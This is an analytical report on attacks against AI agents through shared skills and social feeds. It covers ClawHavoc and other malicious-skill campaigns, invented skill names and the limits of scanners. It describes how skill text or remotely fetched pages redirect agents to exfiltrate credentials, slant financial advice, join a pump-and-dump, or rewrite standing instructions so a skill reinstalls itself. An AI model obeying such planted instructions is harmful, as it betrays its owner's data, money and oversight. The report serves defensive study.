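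On a real feed, a post can reach many agents at once, which partly makes up for a low chance of infecting each one. If 1,000 agents read each infected agent's post, the infection could grow even if each reader's chance of infection, p, were just over 1 in 1,000. But an infected agent's posts would have to reach that many readers and remain convincing, and most new posts on Moltbook quickly disappeared under spam. The simulation suggests that the posts would also become much less effective when agents rewrote them.

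### Copying without an order

Bad behaviour might also spread between agents without anyone ordering it. An agent that sees others take a harmful shortcut could copy them, especially if the shortcut helps it finish its own task. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite earlier research in which an infected agent changed the dispositions of agents it interacted with, without either side noticing.

A filter that detects only orders would probably miss this kind of spread. When Seo and colleagues screened comments with a language model, it flagged all 7,000 that contained an explicit order to the agent, but only seven of the 7,000 that just expressed opinions.

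### Has it happened outside a laboratory?

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched real activity on Moltbook and found several attempts to spread ideas of this kind, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. As of August 2026, no self-spreading attack on a social platform appears to have been publicly documented. The nearest case is Zenity's link experiment, in which agents published their own versions of the test posts. This shows that agents on a live network will copy a stranger's content, but Zenity did not show that other agents went on to copy those versions, and its posts did no harm.

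Public posts can show that a text is being repeated, but not whether an agent has saved it in memory, sent it in private messages or changed its own instructions because of it. An attack that spread in these ways could be hard for outsiders to notice. A large outbreak would probably leave visible traces, such as many unrelated accounts repeating the same unusual text or owners reporting changed files. The absence of a known case is therefore better evidence against a large outbreak than against a small one.

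## What is a skill, and what can its author do to the person who installs it?

A skill is a folder of instructions for an AI agent, often with scripts. After the agent's owner installs one, its author can usually do whatever the agent can do, such as read the owner's files, send messages from the owner's accounts and run programs on the owner's computer. Agents are supposed to follow the instructions in their skills, so the author doesn't have to trick the model, as a stranger attacking it through a post would.

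### What the folder contains

Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard, called Agent Skills, that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. OpenClaw uses it too.

A skill is a folder whose only required file is a text file named SKILL.md. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the file begins with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, which should explain what the skill does and when to use it. The author's instructions follow, in any format. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents, and resources such as templates and images.

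Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes an example skill for PDF files. Its SKILL.md covers PDFs in general, a second text file explains how to fill in forms, and a Python script lists the fields in a form.

An agent that read all its skills in full would quickly use up its context window, so it loads them in stages:

1. When a session starts, the agent's software gives the model the name and description of every installed skill, at a cost of about 100 tokens each.
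2. When a task seems to match a description, the model loads the rest of that skill's SKILL.md, ideally less than 5,000 tokens.
3. If the instructions refer to other files, scripts or web pages, the agent opens or runs them as it needs them.

If the owner asks about the weather, the agent has no reason to load the PDF instructions, but the PDF skill's description is still in the context window. Li and colleagues point out that text hidden in a description can therefore influence an agent that never uses the skill. The model also relies on descriptions to choose a skill, and nothing checks that a skill's instructions match its description.

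The agent can run a script without reading it first, in which case only the script's output enters the model's context. This saves space, but it also prevents the model from detecting harmful code. The agent could read the script first, since it is an ordinary file, but the standard doesn't require this.

### How a skill can do harm

ClawHub has hosted many malicious skills. In the first half of 2026, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five there that had not been blocked. An author can do harm with the instructions alone. Li and colleagues cite a demonstration in which three lines of text in a skill redirected an agent. The author doesn't need to know how to program, because the agent carries out the instructions with its own tools.

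A script can do harm without influencing the model. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks built a skill that supposedly converted images to GIFs. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware, a program that encrypts the owner's files, while the model received normal-looking output. A script may also use software packages from a public registry. If it doesn't specify which version it needs, someone can publish a malicious version later, and the script will run it even though the skill hasn't changed.

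An attacker can also use the documentation to persuade a person to install another program. Many honest skills require one. A summarising skill that comes with OpenClaw, for example, works only if a separate summarising tool is installed. An owner who is used to such requirements may install a program that the attacker wrote. A sandbox around the agent offers no protection, because the owner runs the program outside it.

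A skill written in good faith can also be dangerous if it fetches content that someone else controls. Moltbook's own skill directs agents to fetch instructions from the site. The security company Air Security scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, relied on outside instructions that could change.

In June 2026, Air Security ran a test with a skill whose own files were harmless. Its instructions sent agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled. The skill was reviewed and accepted into a community collection, and the researchers advertised it on Instagram. They then used the page to deliver new instructions. They report that they gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Anyone who takes over a page that an honest skill relies on could do the same.

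Honest authors can also expose users to attack by having a model write their skills. Li and colleagues report that another company, Aikido Security, found skills with instructions to run software packages that did not exist. The model had made up the names, and outsiders later registered them.

### Why a skill counts for more than a post

An active skill's authority depends on the agent's software, so Li and colleagues oversimplify when they say it has the same authority as instructions from the agent's operator. A skill's description often goes into the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. But Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* also describes a simple design in which the model opens SKILL.md with its usual file-reading tool. The skill's instructions then arrive as a tool result, which has as little authority as a web page.

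Even so, a skill gives an attacker an advantage that a web page or a stranger's post does not. The system prompt, a high-ranking source of instructions, tells the model to load the skill and use it for the task, so it has already endorsed the skill's text.

Harmful instructions are also harder to recognise in a skill, because a skill consists of instructions. In a forum discussion, an instruction to send away a file looks out of place. In a skill, the model has to judge whether such an instruction fits the skill's purpose, and it relies on a description written by the same person who wrote the instruction.

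A post normally disappears from the context window when the session ends, unless the agent saves something from it. A skill stays on the computer, and the agent's software offers it to the model in every new session. Agent Skills advises developers to keep a skill's instructions when they shorten a long conversation, because an agent that lost them halfway through a job would do worse work without any visible error. This helps honest skills work properly, but it also keeps malicious instructions in place.

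The owner usually approves a skill only once, and the approval isn't tied to a particular version of the text. According to OpenClaw, its software watches the skill folders by default, and an edited SKILL.md can take effect on the agent's next turn. Deleting a bad skill may not undo the damage, because the skill may already have changed the agent's persistent memory or settings.

### A posting assistant

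Imagine a skill called Post Helper that improves the titles of an agent's forum posts and suggests when to publish them. It needs only the draft and access to one forum account. On a typical OpenClaw installation without a sandbox, it would inherit much more from the agent:

- the owner's files, including those that have nothing to do with posting
- connected email, calendar and messaging accounts
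- the ability to run commands and install programs
- any passwords and keys that the agent can read
- the agent's persistent memory, which it could read and change
- the heartbeat, which lets it work while the owner is asleep

A weather skill would have the same access, because a skill gets its access from the agent regardless of the skill's purpose. If the owner hasn't connected an email account, the agent can't read email, and neither can Post Helper.

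A script that runs outside a sandbox could probably also read keys meant for other skills, because OpenClaw lets owners store a key for each skill and makes these keys available to its main program while the agent is working.

### Packages, browser extensions and phone apps

Skills resemble other software that people download from strangers, but they have fewer of the usual protections.

| | Software packages | Browser extensions | Phone apps | Skills |
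|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Usually those of the program that uses the package | The browser enforces a declared list | The phone enforces a declared list | Usually those of the agent |
| Signing | Varies by registry | Usual in the main stores | Required | Not part of the standard |
| Review before release | Usually none | By the store | By the store | Automated checks on ClawHub |
| Updates | Developers can stay on a fixed version | Usually automatic | Usually automatic | By command on ClawHub, but fetched content can change at any time |

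The standard has an optional field called "allowed-tools". Li and colleagues treat it as a limit on which tools a skill may use and object that some agents ignore it. But Agent Skills describes the listed tools as "pre-approved", which suggests that an agent can use them without asking for confirmation and can still use other tools. If so, an agent that honours the field gives the skill's author more freedom than one that ignores it.

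Phone-style permissions would be hard to apply to a skill's instructions. A phone can identify which app requests the owner's contacts because each app is a separate program. A skill's instructions become part of the text the model works from, so a request to open the owner's mailbox comes from the agent, and the software can't easily determine whether the owner or the skill prompted it. A skill's scripts are easier to confine because they run as separate programs.

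For all these products, a signature shows who published something and whether it has changed, but not whether it is safe. A skill's signature also doesn't cover anything the agent fetches later. Li and colleagues suggest tying the owner's approval to the exact contents of a skill, so any change would require a new approval. They acknowledge that this would not have stopped Air Security's experiment, because the skill's own files never changed.

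OpenAI tried a stricter design in 2023 with plugins for ChatGPT, which ran on their authors' servers, could perform only the operations they listed, and had to pass a review. But making one required programming knowledge, and plugins could not handle complicated procedures. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Skills are popular partly because anyone who can write instructions can make one, which also makes malicious skills easy to produce.

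### How skills reach an agent

People can search for skills on ClawHub, where each page shows the download count and latest security results, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. OpenClaw lets anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old publish there. Attackers have used names that resemble those of popular skills and inflated download counts with automated accounts, so popularity is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

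Other skills arrive through recommendations, such as Air Security's advertisement or the malicious posts that 10a Labs found on Moltbook. A skill can also come inside a software project that the owner downloads for another reason. Agent Skills suggests that agents should load such skills only if the owner has marked the project as trusted.

An agent can also find skills for itself. With OpenClaw's *ClawHub CLI* skill, it can search ClawHub and install what it needs "on the fly". Unless the owner requires approval, nobody has to look at the new skill before the agent uses it.

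Some agents write their own skills. OpenClaw has an experimental add-on for this, which is off by default and can hold each new skill for the owner's approval. The AI company Nous Research says in *Skills System* that its agent Hermes keeps the skills it writes in the same folder as downloaded ones and can change or delete any of them. An agent could save a hostile post's advice as a skill, and the advice would then return in later sessions with the same standing as any other skill.

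### Skills that do not exist

Owners often ask a model which skill to install, and the model may recommend one that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish a malicious skill under one of those names and wait for someone to follow the recommendation.

*Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 15,000 requests to 12 systems: four models on their own and eight combinations of a model and an agent program such as OpenClaw. Five thousand requests were based on questions from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. The other 10,000 used the descriptions of popular published skills, so each had a correct answer. Eleven of the systems had web search because their models had been trained before the skills standard came out.

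The researchers counted a name as invented only if they could not find it in the registries or on GitHub. The share of invented names ranged from 6.5 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0 per cent for a small Ministral model running in the agent program OpenCode. The average was 43.1 per cent for the forum questions and 29.4 per cent for the descriptions.

These figures are shares of the different names a system produced, not the chance that a user gets a false recommendation. Claude Code's rate was 34.6 per cent because 81 of the 234 different names it produced were invented, but it recommended nothing for 90.9 per cent of requests. The forum results may also overstate the problem, because the researchers searched for questions about tools and plugins as well as skills, then asked the systems to answer with skill names.

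The study's totals are also inconsistent. It reports 5,669 different invented names, 92.8 per cent of which came from only one system. Even if all 12 systems had produced each of the remaining names, the counts for the individual systems would total at most 10,179, but they total 18,338. The researchers may have removed some names after a later check, in which case the true rates would be lower.

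Many of the invented names were plain descriptions, such as "file-system-operations", or familiar product names, such as "visual-studio-code". This helps explain why web search did not solve the problem. A search for either phrase returns plenty of results even if no skill has that name.

An attacker also needs the names to be predictable. Yuan and colleagues put 500 of the requests to seven systems ten times each. For requests where Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, its most common invention came up in an average of 7.8 of the ten runs. The smaller open models were much less consistent, averaging 1.5 to 2.0 runs.

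The researchers calculate that an attacker who registered the 500 most common names would cover 57 per cent of the false recommendations in this experiment. The experiment repeated the same 500 requests, which made the same names likely to recur. Real users ask far more varied questions, so the figure would probably be much lower among them.

To test whether a false recommendation could lead to an installation, the researchers published a harmless skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code often invented. They repeated the original request in a sandbox, and Claude Code recommended the name again. When they told it to install the skill, it found and installed their version. The attack can work, but the researchers tested only one name and gave the order to install themselves. They did not study how often real users would give that order.

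ClawHub's current instructions put the publisher's name before the skill's name in the install command, so an invented skill name alone may no longer lead directly to a skill there. An agent can still search for the name, as Claude Code did on GitHub.

Asking a model to check its own suggestions helped little. Models asked whether particular skills existed did barely better than chance, mainly because they rejected most real skills along with the invented ones. Giving a model the names of ten real skills related to the request worked much better. Across four open models, it cut the average share of invented names from 40.8 to 3.2 per cent. Even with this help, no model recommended the correct skill more than 16 per cent of the time.

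A list of real names also stops helping once an attacker registers an invented one, because the malicious skill can then appear on the list. Yuan and colleagues suggest that registries reserve the names that models invent most often, so that nobody can publish under them. This would protect the most predictable names, but most of the invented names came from only one system, and a registry could not reserve them all in advance.

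## How many malicious skills have been found, and what did they do?

Security companies found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub in early February 2026. The largest count since then, from October, is 6,637 across several sources. Most of the early ones belonged to one campaign that got people to install password-stealing software. Some later skills stole software developers' keys, and others made money by slanting an agent's advice or using its funds to promote a cryptocurrency. The install counters for some of these skills reached hundreds of thousands, but nobody knows how many people were harmed.

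### A top-ranked skill that sent data out

Around the end of January, Cisco researchers Chang, Narajala and Habler used a scanner the company had just released to test "What Would Elon Do?", which ranked first among OpenClaw skills. The scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical, according to AllMind's *Personal AI Agents like Moltbot Are a Security Nightmare*, a summary of the researchers' post. The skill silently sent data out.

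It is unclear whether this was a real attack. AllMind describes the skill as malicious and the work of a third party. But Evoke Security's *OpenClaw Security Risks* mentions that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a disarmed backdoor skill on the registry at around the same time, so at least one early sample was a demonstration. The skill Cisco tested may have been a demonstration too.

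### ClawHavoc

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, and his OpenClaw agent, Alex, audited all 2,857 skills on the ClawHub registry and classed 341 as malicious (Koi, 2026). Yomtov checked every finding. According to Koi's account, which is written in Alex's voice, the audit followed a question from the agent, which regularly installed new skills from ClawHub, about who was vetting them. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported the findings on 3 February.

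Of the 341 skills, 335 used nearly the same method, and Koi named the campaign behind them ClawHavoc. Each of these skills had professional-looking documentation that listed another program to install as a prerequisite. On Windows, that program was a trojan, malware disguised as something useful, and it could record what the owner typed. On a Mac, it appeared to be Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent through Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer copies saved passwords, browser data and documents, and can take the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

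The attackers disguised many of the skills as tools for people likely to have money or cryptocurrency worth stealing. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers, and 34 bots for the prediction market Polymarket. Others had wider appeal, including 57 tools for YouTube. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, so someone who mistyped its name could get one of them instead. Koi's categories add up to 345 skills rather than 335, so a few may have been counted twice.

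The six remaining skills worked differently. Two were functional Polymarket tools with a backdoor that gave the attacker control of the computer when someone ran an ordinary search. One posed as a weather tool and sent out the file where OpenClaw kept its keys. The last three required users to install a fake login program. Koi lists them separately from ClawHavoc, but the program's Mac version came from the same server, so the same people may have been responsible.

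On 2 February, VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, also reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender classed about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks as malicious.

By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824. The new ones included fake tools for scanning skills for malware. ClawHub had grown faster, to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12 to under 8 per cent.

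### A replacement within a day

Removing a skill did not stop its author from publishing another. On 2 February, Snyk, which sells software security tools, identified a skill that posed as the official program for managing ClawHub skills. It had 7,743 downloads. The skill disappeared from ClawHub the next day, and later that day a Snyk engineer found a copy under a slightly different name. The copy already had nearly 100 installations, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*.

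Both versions promised to speed up skill publishing, which would appeal mainly to experienced users. They used the same server as ClawHavoc, and the first version's name appears in Koi's list of 341, so Snyk and Koi were describing parts of one campaign.

### Fraud carried out through agents

After the February findings, ClawHub began screening published skills, but the five that Unit 42 found between February and May were still available. OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42 reported them.

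Three of the five followed the pattern of the first campaign. Two were supposedly assistants for TradingView, a financial charting site, but their instructions for Mac users included a step that installed a password stealer. The third delivered Atomic Stealer from the server the attackers had used in February. The security company JFrog had publicly exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

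The other two skills were of a new kind, because they stole no passwords and installed no malware. One, Money Radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site before answering any financial question, and to use the links on that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice agents gave at any time by changing the list.

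Plenty of honest websites earn money from such links, but owners who ask their agent to compare banks expect it to work for them. With Money Radar, a stranger with a financial interest had chosen the products, and the agent recommended them to its owner in its own words. Unit 42 had also seen the site in earlier malicious campaigns.

Agents that installed the other skill, Let's Send It, paid SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, into a wallet controlled by the skill's operator. When enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new joke cryptocurrency at the lowest price before giving the agents their share. The coin then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated buying for real demand. The operator could sell at the higher price and leave later buyers with the loss.

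Unit 42 describes this as a novel case of a pump-and-dump scheme run through a network of agents, but does not report how many agents joined or how much they paid. The outside buyers could lose money even if they had no agent.

### Copies of Paperclip

The largest case by install count was on skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August, traces it to a GitHub account whose owner Zenity calls Karli. On 2 July, Karli copied the whole source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills, and published the copy under a very similar organisation name.

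The copied skills were identical to the real ones when they appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, and they began to collect installs. On 11 July, Karli added a set-up guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program from Karli's server. The program searched for developers' credentials, including keys to cloud services, databases and code repositories, and sent Karli whatever it found. That day, the skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list.

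The skills stayed up for three more weeks. By 2 August, the family's install counters totalled more than 1.7 million. Vercel and GitHub then removed the skills and the code within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, is older than the skills registry and seems to have been watched much more closely. Karli had also published two malicious packages there, and other researchers had spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

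Zenity (2026) also tested thousands of other public skills by having an agent use them in a sandbox, and reported that dozens were malicious. More than 30 per cent of these made the agent download and run malware. One told the agent to change its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Another took the place of the tool that Claude uses to create skills, without notifying the owner.

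### The latest findings

In October, VirusTotal published an analysis of 35,878 skills it had received for checking, and classed 6,637 of them (18.5 per cent) as malicious (*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, 2026). Of the malicious skills, 62 per cent contained no malicious code; the harmful part was written in ordinary language in their documentation.

The skills VirusTotal describes affected their owners in very different ways. A skill for sending sales emails secretly copied every message and the owner's research to an outside address. Another, for looking up World Health Organization statistics, always gave a false figure for malaria in Nigeria. A third encouraged agents to visit a discussion site between tasks without telling their owners, and had them save a note in persistent memory that they had unread replies there. The note could keep sending an agent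 back even after the owner deleted the skill.

Only 90 of the malicious skills hid their instructions from a person reading the file, and some of these were harmless demonstrations. In most of the others, a careful reader could have seen the instructions, but they might have looked routine.

A campaign called TrojanPony was still active at the end of November. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that since July the attackers had been publishing copies of popular skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that installed a password stealer on Windows. The copies behave like the originals, so an owner has little reason to suspect them. OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026) reports almost 500 infected code repositories, and one copy was still listed on skills.sh on 29 November.

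### Deceiving the person or the model

ClawHavoc mainly deceived people. Owners read that a skill needed another program and installed that too. Even a model that recognised every prompt injection would not have protected an owner who installed the program by hand, because the model was not involved.

The Paperclip copies deceived the model. Owners had asked their agents for help with Paperclip, and the agents found and followed what looked like the official set-up guide. Money Radar deceived both the model, which treated the publisher's list as a reliable source, and the owner, who then trusted the model's advice.

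In some cases, neither the owner nor the model chose the harmful act. The two backdoored Polymarket tools did what they promised, but the code that ran during a search also contained the attack. The owner had been deceived earlier, when choosing the skill.

The first two groups can overlap, because many agents can run commands themselves. Koi describes ClawHavoc's false prerequisites as instructions that users followed, but Unit 42 describes them as instructions to the agent. The same sentence in a skill's documentation could deceive either a user or an agent. Some of the skills in VirusTotal's 62 per cent without malicious code may therefore have targeted the owner rather than the model.

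Academic researchers sorted confirmed malicious skills by the attacker's goal into data thieves, which steal credentials, and agent hijackers, which use instructions to change what the agent decides. One actor was responsible for 54.1 per cent of the confirmed cases, using templated skills that imitated known brands. Many of the hostile posts on Moltbook likewise came from very few people.

### Vulnerable or malicious?

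A malicious skill is one its author built to do harm. A vulnerable skill has a flaw that someone else could exploit, such as careless password handling. Its author may have meant no harm, and the flaw may never cause any damage.

Snyk's audit, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh and found at least one critical security issue in 534 of them, or 13.4 per cent. It confirmed only 76 malicious payloads, equal to about 1.9 per cent of the sample. Quoting 13.4 per cent as the share of malicious skills therefore overstates the confirmed share about sevenfold.

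Snyk also says that a skill installed in the past month has a 13 per cent chance of containing a critical flaw. This would be true only if people chose skills at random. Most people probably install popular ones, which could be safer or more dangerous than average.

The antivirus company ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and flagged about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

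### Why the totals cannot be added up

| Who counted | Date (2026) | Sample | What was counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Early February | OpenClaw skills from the first weeks | Malicious | Not stated | About 17% |
| Koi | Early February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh | Critical security issue | 534 | 13.4% |
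| | | | Confirmed malicious payloads | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi | 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Unit 42 | February–May | ClawHub, number not stated | Malicious and not blocked | 5 | Not stated |
| ESET, cited by Expert Insights | First half of the year | About 900,000 | Suspicious | About 25,000 | 2.8% |
| | | | Malicious | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Zenity | August | Thousands from public registries | Malicious | Dozens | Not stated |
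| VirusTotal | October | 35,878 submitted skills | Malicious | 6,637 | 18.5% |

The samples overlap. Koi's count of 824 includes its earlier 341, and Snyk examined the same registry a few days after Koi. VirusTotal and ESET may well have received copies of the same skills. Many of the skills are also copies of one another, so even a total without overlap would be a poor measure of how many different attacks exist.

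Removals lower later counts. Koi had given ClawHub its list before Snyk took its sample on 5 February, and some of the listed skills were already gone. This probably explains part of the gap between Koi's 341 and Snyk's 76. Snyk also used a stricter test, counting payloads it had confirmed.

The registries were also growing quickly. ClawHub had 2,857 skills at the start of February, and *ClawHub Security Signals*, a later dataset, contains 67,453 from OpenClaw. Paubox reports that between March and May, the number of skills ESET had scanned rose from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, and the number of malicious ones from about 600 to more than 3,000. Defenders therefore had about five times as many malicious skills to find, but the malicious share fell from 1 per cent to about a third of 1 per cent, so an owner who picked a skill at random was less likely to get a malicious one.

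VirusTotal's 18.5 per cent is more than 50 times ESET's share, but VirusTotal analysed skills that had been submitted to it, and people are more likely to submit a file that worries them. ESET's figure is probably the better estimate of the share of published skills that are malicious, although it depends on what ESET's scanner can recognise. Koi's audit is the most convincing for ClawHub in early February, because it covered the entire registry and Koi published the names of all 341 malicious skills it found.

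Nearly all these companies sell protection against the malicious skills they count. Koi released a skill-checking tool alongside its audit, and Zenity used the press release for its scanner to announce that it had found dozens of malicious skills. Cisco offers a skill scanner and a program for managing OpenClaw's security. The companies are also not all independent of one another, since Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, now lists Koi's product among its own.

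The companies' commercial interest is no reason to dismiss their findings, because they published details that others can check, and the registries removed skills after seeing the evidence. That interest shows more in how they describe the danger. For example, Zenity reported in a press release that a malicious skill had more than 250,000 installs, but wrote on a product page, *Your Skills Might Be Working For Someone Else*, that the same skill had "reached 250,000 machines".

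### What download counts show about victims

An install counter records how many times a skill has been downloaded. One person may install a skill on three computers, and an automated system may download it again on every run. Researchers who audit a registry also download the malicious skills, and some attackers inflate the counters.

The total of 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip copies is probably much larger than the number of people who installed them. Zenity added up the install counts of all the skills in the family, several of which had nearly 300,000 each. The skills came from the same repository and referred to one another, so many people probably installed the whole set. If everyone did, the total would represent fewer than 300,000 installations of the set, some of them by the same people.

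Some of those installs also took place before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. After that date, the harmful instruction was in a guide that the agent was supposed to open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip, so an agent that already had Paperclip running might never have read it. Zenity therefore advises owners to treat a computer as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and to investigate further if they only installed the skill.

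Press coverage did not always distinguish installs from victims. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that the installs are not unique victims. TechRadar ran the headline *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, but the article acknowledges that Zenity could not say how many victims there were.

The gap between downloads and victims is even wider for ClawHavoc, because the skill did no harm until the owner or the agent also installed the false prerequisite. The 7,743 downloads of the fake ClawHub tool are therefore more likely to overstate the number of infected computers than to understate it. However, download counts can also be too low, because they leave out copies that someone passed on directly or put in another repository. Zenity warns that the Paperclip instructions may survive in such copies.

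The closest thing to a count of affected agents is still the 26,000 from Air Security's own test with a harmless skill (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

Koi, Snyk, Unit 42 and Zenity do not identify anyone who lost money or data to the skills they describe, and they give no totals for such losses. They did confirm that the attacks worked. Koi traced the Mac attack to a working password stealer, and Zenity watched the Paperclip program collect credentials in its sandbox. Given the number of downloads, somebody has probably been robbed. But losses are hard to confirm, because a stolen password may be used months later, and its owner may never connect the theft with a skill.

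ESET describes software-debugging skills that stole login keys and installed a program to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. The skills tried to open remote connections only to the local network, which suggests that someone was testing them in a laboratory. Some of the skills in the totals may therefore never have been aimed at real victims.

The loss from Let's Send It would be the easiest to measure, because Solana payments are public and anyone who knows the operator's wallets could add up what the agents sent. Unit 42 has not published a total.

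## Can checks catch a malicious skill before it does harm?

Checks catch some malicious skills, mainly those that contain known malware, but an owner can't rely on any check. The biggest gap is that registries and reviewers examine a skill's files, while an agent using the skill may also follow instructions from a web page that someone can change after the check. Air Security's June 2026 test skill got past several scanners and a human review this way.

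### Who may publish

When the ClawHub registry opened, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old, according to OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of security risks. The registry did not review skills or require signatures, and one account could publish any number of skills.

The age rule makes an attacker wait a week, but it doesn't check who the publisher is or what the skill does. OWASP attributes 1,184 malicious skills in the ClawHavoc campaign to 12 accounts, an average of almost 100 each. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would probably have slowed the attackers more than the age rule did.

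An honest publisher can also lose control of a skill, and checks on new publishers don't protect against this. According to *Plugin4Shell*, a report by Air Security (AIR), someone took over the code repositories behind 925 skills that were already in use, affecting 134,000 agents.

### Automated scanning

OpenClaw announced on 7 February 2026, a few days after the first reports of ClawHavoc, that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub, as Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* records. OpenClaw describes the process roughly as follows:

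1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into one archive and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the archive changes.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed identical files, ClawHub uses that verdict.
3. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the archive. VirusTotal checks it for known malware, and a Gemini model summarises what the skill does, such as whether it downloads programs or reads sensitive data.
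4. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict automatically. It adds a warning to suspicious ones but leaves them available, and it blocks downloads of malicious ones.
5. It scans every active skill again each day.

OpenClaw warned from the start that the scan would not catch everything, because a harmful instruction in ordinary language has no virus signature. In October, VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62 per cent of the malicious skills it analysed, so detecting those depends on how well a model understands the text. OWASP, however, cites Snyk's February research as evidence that every malicious skill combined harmful code with harmful instructions. But Snyk had confirmed only 76 malicious payloads, and it took its sample two days before OpenClaw announced the scan. Attackers may have moved to plain text since then, or Snyk and VirusTotal may have classified similar skills differently.

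By June, ClawHub had added a second scanner that uses another model to examine each skill. The default model was GPT-5.5, according to *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), a review of skill registries by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawHub also accepted only certain file types, which kept out archives and compiled programs. Trail of Bits is otherwise scathing about the registries, but it thinks this rule makes many attacks harder and inconveniences honest authors very little.

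Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub, so the scan missed some. This count doesn't show what share the scan missed, because it leaves out the skills that ClawHub blocked.

Owners can also scan skills themselves. Cisco's free, open-source scanner searches for suspicious patterns, traces how data moves through a skill's scripts, and uses a language model to assess the whole skill. Another model then removes duplicate findings and likely false alarms. NVIDIA also has a scanner, and the registry skills.sh shows results from the outside companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. The Hacker News (2026) explains that all of these examine only the SKILL.md file and whatever comes with it, and mentions research showing that scanners often give conflicting results for the same skill.

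Researchers have studied ways to evade these scanners, and Trail of Bits concludes from its own tests that organisations should not leave the decision to a scanner.

### False alarms

Legitimate skills sometimes do things that look like an attack. Trail of Bits found an example in Anthropic's official skills for Office documents, which include a script that changes how another program runs so that it will work in a restricted environment. Trail of Bits could hardly imagine more suspicious behaviour, but Cisco's scanner rated it a low risk in one part of its analysis and a medium risk in another, apparently because the skill included a convincing explanation. That explanation was true, but a malicious author can write a convincing false one.

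Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, asked several models whether skills were safe to use. The models identified most of the skills to which the researchers had added harmful instructions. They also wrongly rejected between 1 and 12 per cent of the clean skills, which gives some idea of how often models raise false alarms.

Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 33 are malicious, about the share that ESET found. A scanner that catches all 33 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will produce about 100 false alarms, so only one warning in four will be correct. If it wrongly flags 12 per cent, there will be about 1,200 false alarms, and only one warning in 37 will be correct. The study used 23 different skills, so its percentages are rough, but the calculation helps explain why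 ClawHub doesn't block everything suspicious. Users who keep seeing false alarms will probably learn to ignore warnings.

Most of the models also did badly when an unusual instruction was legitimate. For instance, Schmotz and colleagues told them that the organisation had approved backups to a particular server, but most still rejected skills that followed this policy. A company that scans its own internal skills could therefore get more false alarms than a public registry.

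### Human review and AIR's test

A human reviewer can ask whether an instruction makes sense for the skill's purpose, but this takes time. ClawHub grew by almost 8,000 skills in the first half of February. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would have taken about 1,300 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for 16 people. OpenAI used human and automated checks for its ChatGPT plugins, but today's major skill marketplaces require no security review before publication, according to Li and colleagues. ClawHub's automated scan is a partial exception.

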